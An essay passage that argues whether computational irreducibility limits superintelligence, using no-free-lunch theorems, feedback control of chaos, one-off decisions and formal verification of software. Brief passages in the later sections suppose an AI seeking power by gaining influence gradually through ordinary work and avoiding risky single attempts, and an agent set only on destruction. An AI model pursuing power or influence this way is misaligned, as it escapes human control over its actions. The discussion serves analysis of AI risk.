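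A sample of typical runs is less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen on a particular occasion. The designer of a reservoir can use it to estimate how often summers will be dry, but not to predict whether next summer will be. Lee's rocket example shows another weakness. No one can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide what to leave out, which requires knowing how rockets fail. If they don't know that fuel sloshing in a tank can throw a rocket off course, they may fail to account for it in both the design and the simulator. Running the simulator thousands of times would then not reveal the fault.

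### What intelligence can do besides finding structure

The third premise has some support from mathematics. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, all search methods that never look in the same place twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem of a given size. Suppose someone hides a prize behind one of 1,000 doors, chosen at random. We will open 500.5 doors on average, whatever order we choose. A genius can do no better than anyone else unless the person who hid the prize had a habit that the genius can discover.

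But someone could also find the prize sooner by building a machine that opens doors faster or by using a metal detector, and neither involves finding a pattern in where prizes go. The corresponding improvements in prediction are faster hardware, better measurement and better choice of experiments. A defender of the argument can reply that these improvements are not intelligence, but a more intelligent inventor would probably come up with better ones.

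Faster hardware can speed up the computation of an irreducible process, because irreducibility limits how far the number of steps can be cut, not how fast each step runs. The chips that solved Rivest's time-lock puzzle in two months performed every one of its 80 trillion squarings. Raye lists several physical limits on computers. Under one of them, Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Present chips are still far from this limit, using thousands of times more energy per operation.

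Speed doesn't help much when the work grows exponentially. If a search over n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. Similarly, in chaotic systems, a large gain in measurement precision extends the forecast by only a fixed, modest amount.

Choosing better experiments can save more. Suppose that one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated and that a test takes a day, however small the sample. Testing one bottle a day could take 999 days. Instead, the bottles can be numbered from 0 to 999 in binary, with one mixture prepared for each of the ten digits. Each bottle contributes a drop to the mixtures for the digits that are 1 in its number. If bottle 5 (0000000101) is contaminated, the mixtures for the first and third digits from the right test positive. Testing all ten mixtures at once identifies the bottle in one day.

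The planner has predicted nothing about the chemistry, and each test still takes a full day. She has used structure in the set of possible answers, so the third premise is true in a broad sense. But the project is 999 times faster in the worst case, even though the physical process it depends on has no shortcut.

Experiments are also necessary where observation alone can't settle a question. If people who take a certain drug recover more often, the drug may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Raye points out that in some cases no amount of observation can distinguish such explanations, so even a superintelligence would have to intervene. A trial that assigns the drug at random can distinguish them. Trials take time and access to patients, but a more intelligent researcher would need fewer of them.

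### A project that is one fifth irreducible

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that if some of a program has to run serially, adding processors speeds up only the rest. We can apply the same arithmetic to intelligence: if part of a task can't be skipped, greater intelligence would speed up only the rest. The figures here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the irreducible share of any real field of research.

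Suppose a project takes 100 months, with 80 months of work that a cleverer team could do faster and 20 months of irreducible work. If cleverness makes the first part s times faster, the project takes 80/s + 20 months. However large s is, the project takes at least 20 months, so cleverness alone makes it at most five times faster. The last column shows the project's length if the irreducible part also runs on machines that are four times faster.

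| Speed-up of the reducible part | Speed-up of the whole project | With fourfold faster machines for the irreducible part |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 20 |

The first two columns show why someone might expect little from a superintelligence. A team a hundred times faster at the reducible work needs only about a quarter less time than a team ten times faster. But the limit of a fivefold speedup assumes that the irreducible part takes the same amount of time. If that part consists of computing, faster machines raise the limit. If it consists of ten laboratory trials that take two months each, faster computers won't help, but choosing better trials might reduce the number needed to five, which would halve the irreducible part and raise the limit to tenfold.

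Even a fivefold gain would cut fifty years of research to ten. The illustration also assumes that the team must do this particular project, but a more intelligent team might reach the same goal by a different route that involves less irreducible work.

### Steering without a long forecast

People control many things that they can't predict for long. This weakens the further conclusion, which assumes that power requires predicting irreducible systems far ahead. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without a forecast of the weather or of who will open a window. It repeatedly measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off in response, which engineers call *feedback*.

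Rule 30 shows how much easier control can be than prediction. Nobody knows a quick way to find the colour of the centre cell at step 1,000,000, but we could choose that colour if we were allowed to recolour one cell just before that step. The centre cell takes its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. To make the centre black, we would colour the left neighbour black if the other two cells were white, and white otherwise. If we could do this at every step, we could make the centre column follow any sequence we liked.

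#### Holding a chaotic system in place

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method in 1990 for controlling chaotic systems with small corrections. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many orbits that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These orbits are unstable, so the system soon leaves any of them, but it keeps coming close to them again. The controller chooses one orbit, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes small adjustments to push the system back whenever it starts to drift away.

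We can try this on the logistic map, which replaces x with rx(1 − x), where r is normally 4. The simplest repeating orbit is the point x = 0.75, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. If x is off by a small amount d, the next value is off by about −2d, so the error changes sign and doubles. Raising r by a small amount c adds about 0.75 × 0.25 × c = 0.1875c to the next value. To cancel the error, we need 0.1875c = 2d, so c is about 10.7 times d.

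Suppose x is 0.752, so d = 0.002. We raise r by about 0.021 for one step, then measure x again and make a new correction.

| Step | Without control | With control |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.7520 | 0.7520 |
| 1 | 0.7460 | 0.7500 |
| 2 | 0.7580 | 0.7500 |
| 4 | 0.7813 | 0.7500 |
| 6 | 0.8654 | 0.7500 |
| 8 | 0.9953 | 0.7500 |
| 9 | 0.0186 | 0.7500 |

The corrections don't need exact measurements. If we can measure x only to within 0.001, feedback still keeps it within about 0.002 of the target for as long as we keep correcting. A forecast based on one such measurement would fail after about nine steps, because the error doubles with each step. A longer forecast would need more digits of the starting state, whereas feedback lets us collect the information a little at a time.

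The method has limits. If we can change r by at most 0.1, we can only act when x is within about 0.009 of the target. Without control, x is that close about one step in 73, so we may have to wait a hundred steps or more. We also need something to adjust. In 1990, William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano used a magnetic field to control a chaotically swaying metal ribbon, but nobody has a comparable control for the Earth's weather.

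Where control is possible, chaos can even be an advantage, because small pushes eventually have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA used several passes of the Moon and relatively little fuel to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet, which it reached in 1985. Similarly, in Heninger's pinball example, nobody can predict the ball for long, but good players keep it in play by catching it with the flippers and aiming again.

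#### Making the world easier to predict

An agent can also replace an unpredictable system with one designed to be predictable. In a digital chip, the voltage in a wire varies slightly all the time, but each logic gate treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and outputs a clean signal. This removes small errors at every gate before they can grow, so a computer can carry out billions of steps without going wrong. People do much the same on a larger scale when they build canals and railways.

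Winning a contest requires even less prediction. In *Complexity No Bar to AI* (2014), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that complexity limits apply to people as well as to AI, so they don't stop an AI from outperforming people, and that small advantages can have large consequences. A forecaster with a 52 per cent chance of winning each of 1,000 independent even-money bets has about an 89 per cent chance of winning more than half of them.

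Some uses of power need little foresight. One reader of Lee's article commented that destruction is far easier than creation, and that disabling vehicles is easier than navigating traffic. The limits Lee describes might therefore do little to hold back an agent that only wanted to cause harm.

### Events that happen only once

Feedback works only if we can intervene repeatedly and correct errors before they grow too large. In the Rule 30 example, we must be able to recolour a cell at the right moment. Someone who can only choose the starting row still has to predict what it will produce. If the error doubles at every step and our measurement is three steps old, the error is already eight times what we measured.

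Many decisions that people associate with power allow only one attempt. Lee imagines an AI that plans an invasion of Taiwan for the Chinese government. It would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether there are weapons that China doesn't know about, and what the American public would support. It couldn't deduce these facts from first principles, and China couldn't run practice invasions to collect data. Similarly, the forecaster with the 52 per cent record is likely to come out ahead over a thousand bets, but her advantage is worth almost nothing in a single one.

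This argument is a strong reply to the claim that a superintelligence could foresee a war or a revolution in detail. But even an invasion consists of many smaller decisions, and a commander can use feedback by seeing what has happened and responding faster than the enemy. A planner can also prefer plans that succeed in most of the futures she can imagine, or wait for a better opportunity. An AI that wanted power could avoid risky single attempts and gain influence gradually, through ordinary work that gives it constant feedback.

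One-off events are difficult for people as well as AI. A commenter on the Wolfram debate argues that people may get only one attempt to build a superintelligence with acceptable goals. If so, feedback wouldn't help people make that decision, and it might not help a superintelligence trying to take control either. It isn't obvious which side this favours.

### Guarantees about an AI's behaviour

Irreducibility can also be a reason to worry about AI. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) writes that irreducibility limits any attempt to predict how the history of AI will unfold. He also applies the idea to individual AI systems. If a system does irreducible computation, we can't know everything it will do without running it, so we can't guarantee in advance that it will never do something we don't want. We could insist on systems whose behaviour we can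 foresee, but he thinks we would then give up much of the computing power that makes AI useful.

Raye relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. According to the theorem, no method can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Raye concludes that a superintelligence could understand another one only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running the original. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it only rules out a method that works for every program. Simulation also wouldn't settle some questions. If we simulate a program for a year and it hasn't printed a certain word, we still don't know whether it ever will.

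A programmer can choose to write a program that she can prove something about. If a very complicated program calculates doses for an insulin pump, we can add a final instruction that replaces any dose above 10 units with 10 units. We may be unable to predict tomorrow's dose, but it will not exceed 10 units as long as the pump runs the instruction correctly. Similarly, Rule 110 is universal, yet we can prove that the block 01010 never appears after the starting row. So we can guarantee one property of a system without being able to predict the rest of its behaviour, and Wolfram's trade-off is less severe than it sounds.

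Engineers have proved useful properties of real software. In 2009 a team in Australia published a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, such as that a network always gives certain advice when another aircraft is in a particular position. Each network had 300 internal units, whereas large language models have billions of parameters and nobody designed them to be easy to verify.

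We also have to state a property exactly before we can prove it. "The dose never exceeds 10 units" is exact, but whether 10 units is safe depends on the patient. "Never harms anyone" has no agreed formal definition. To prove it, we would also need to predict how the system's actions would affect people, and we can't do that with a proof about the program alone.
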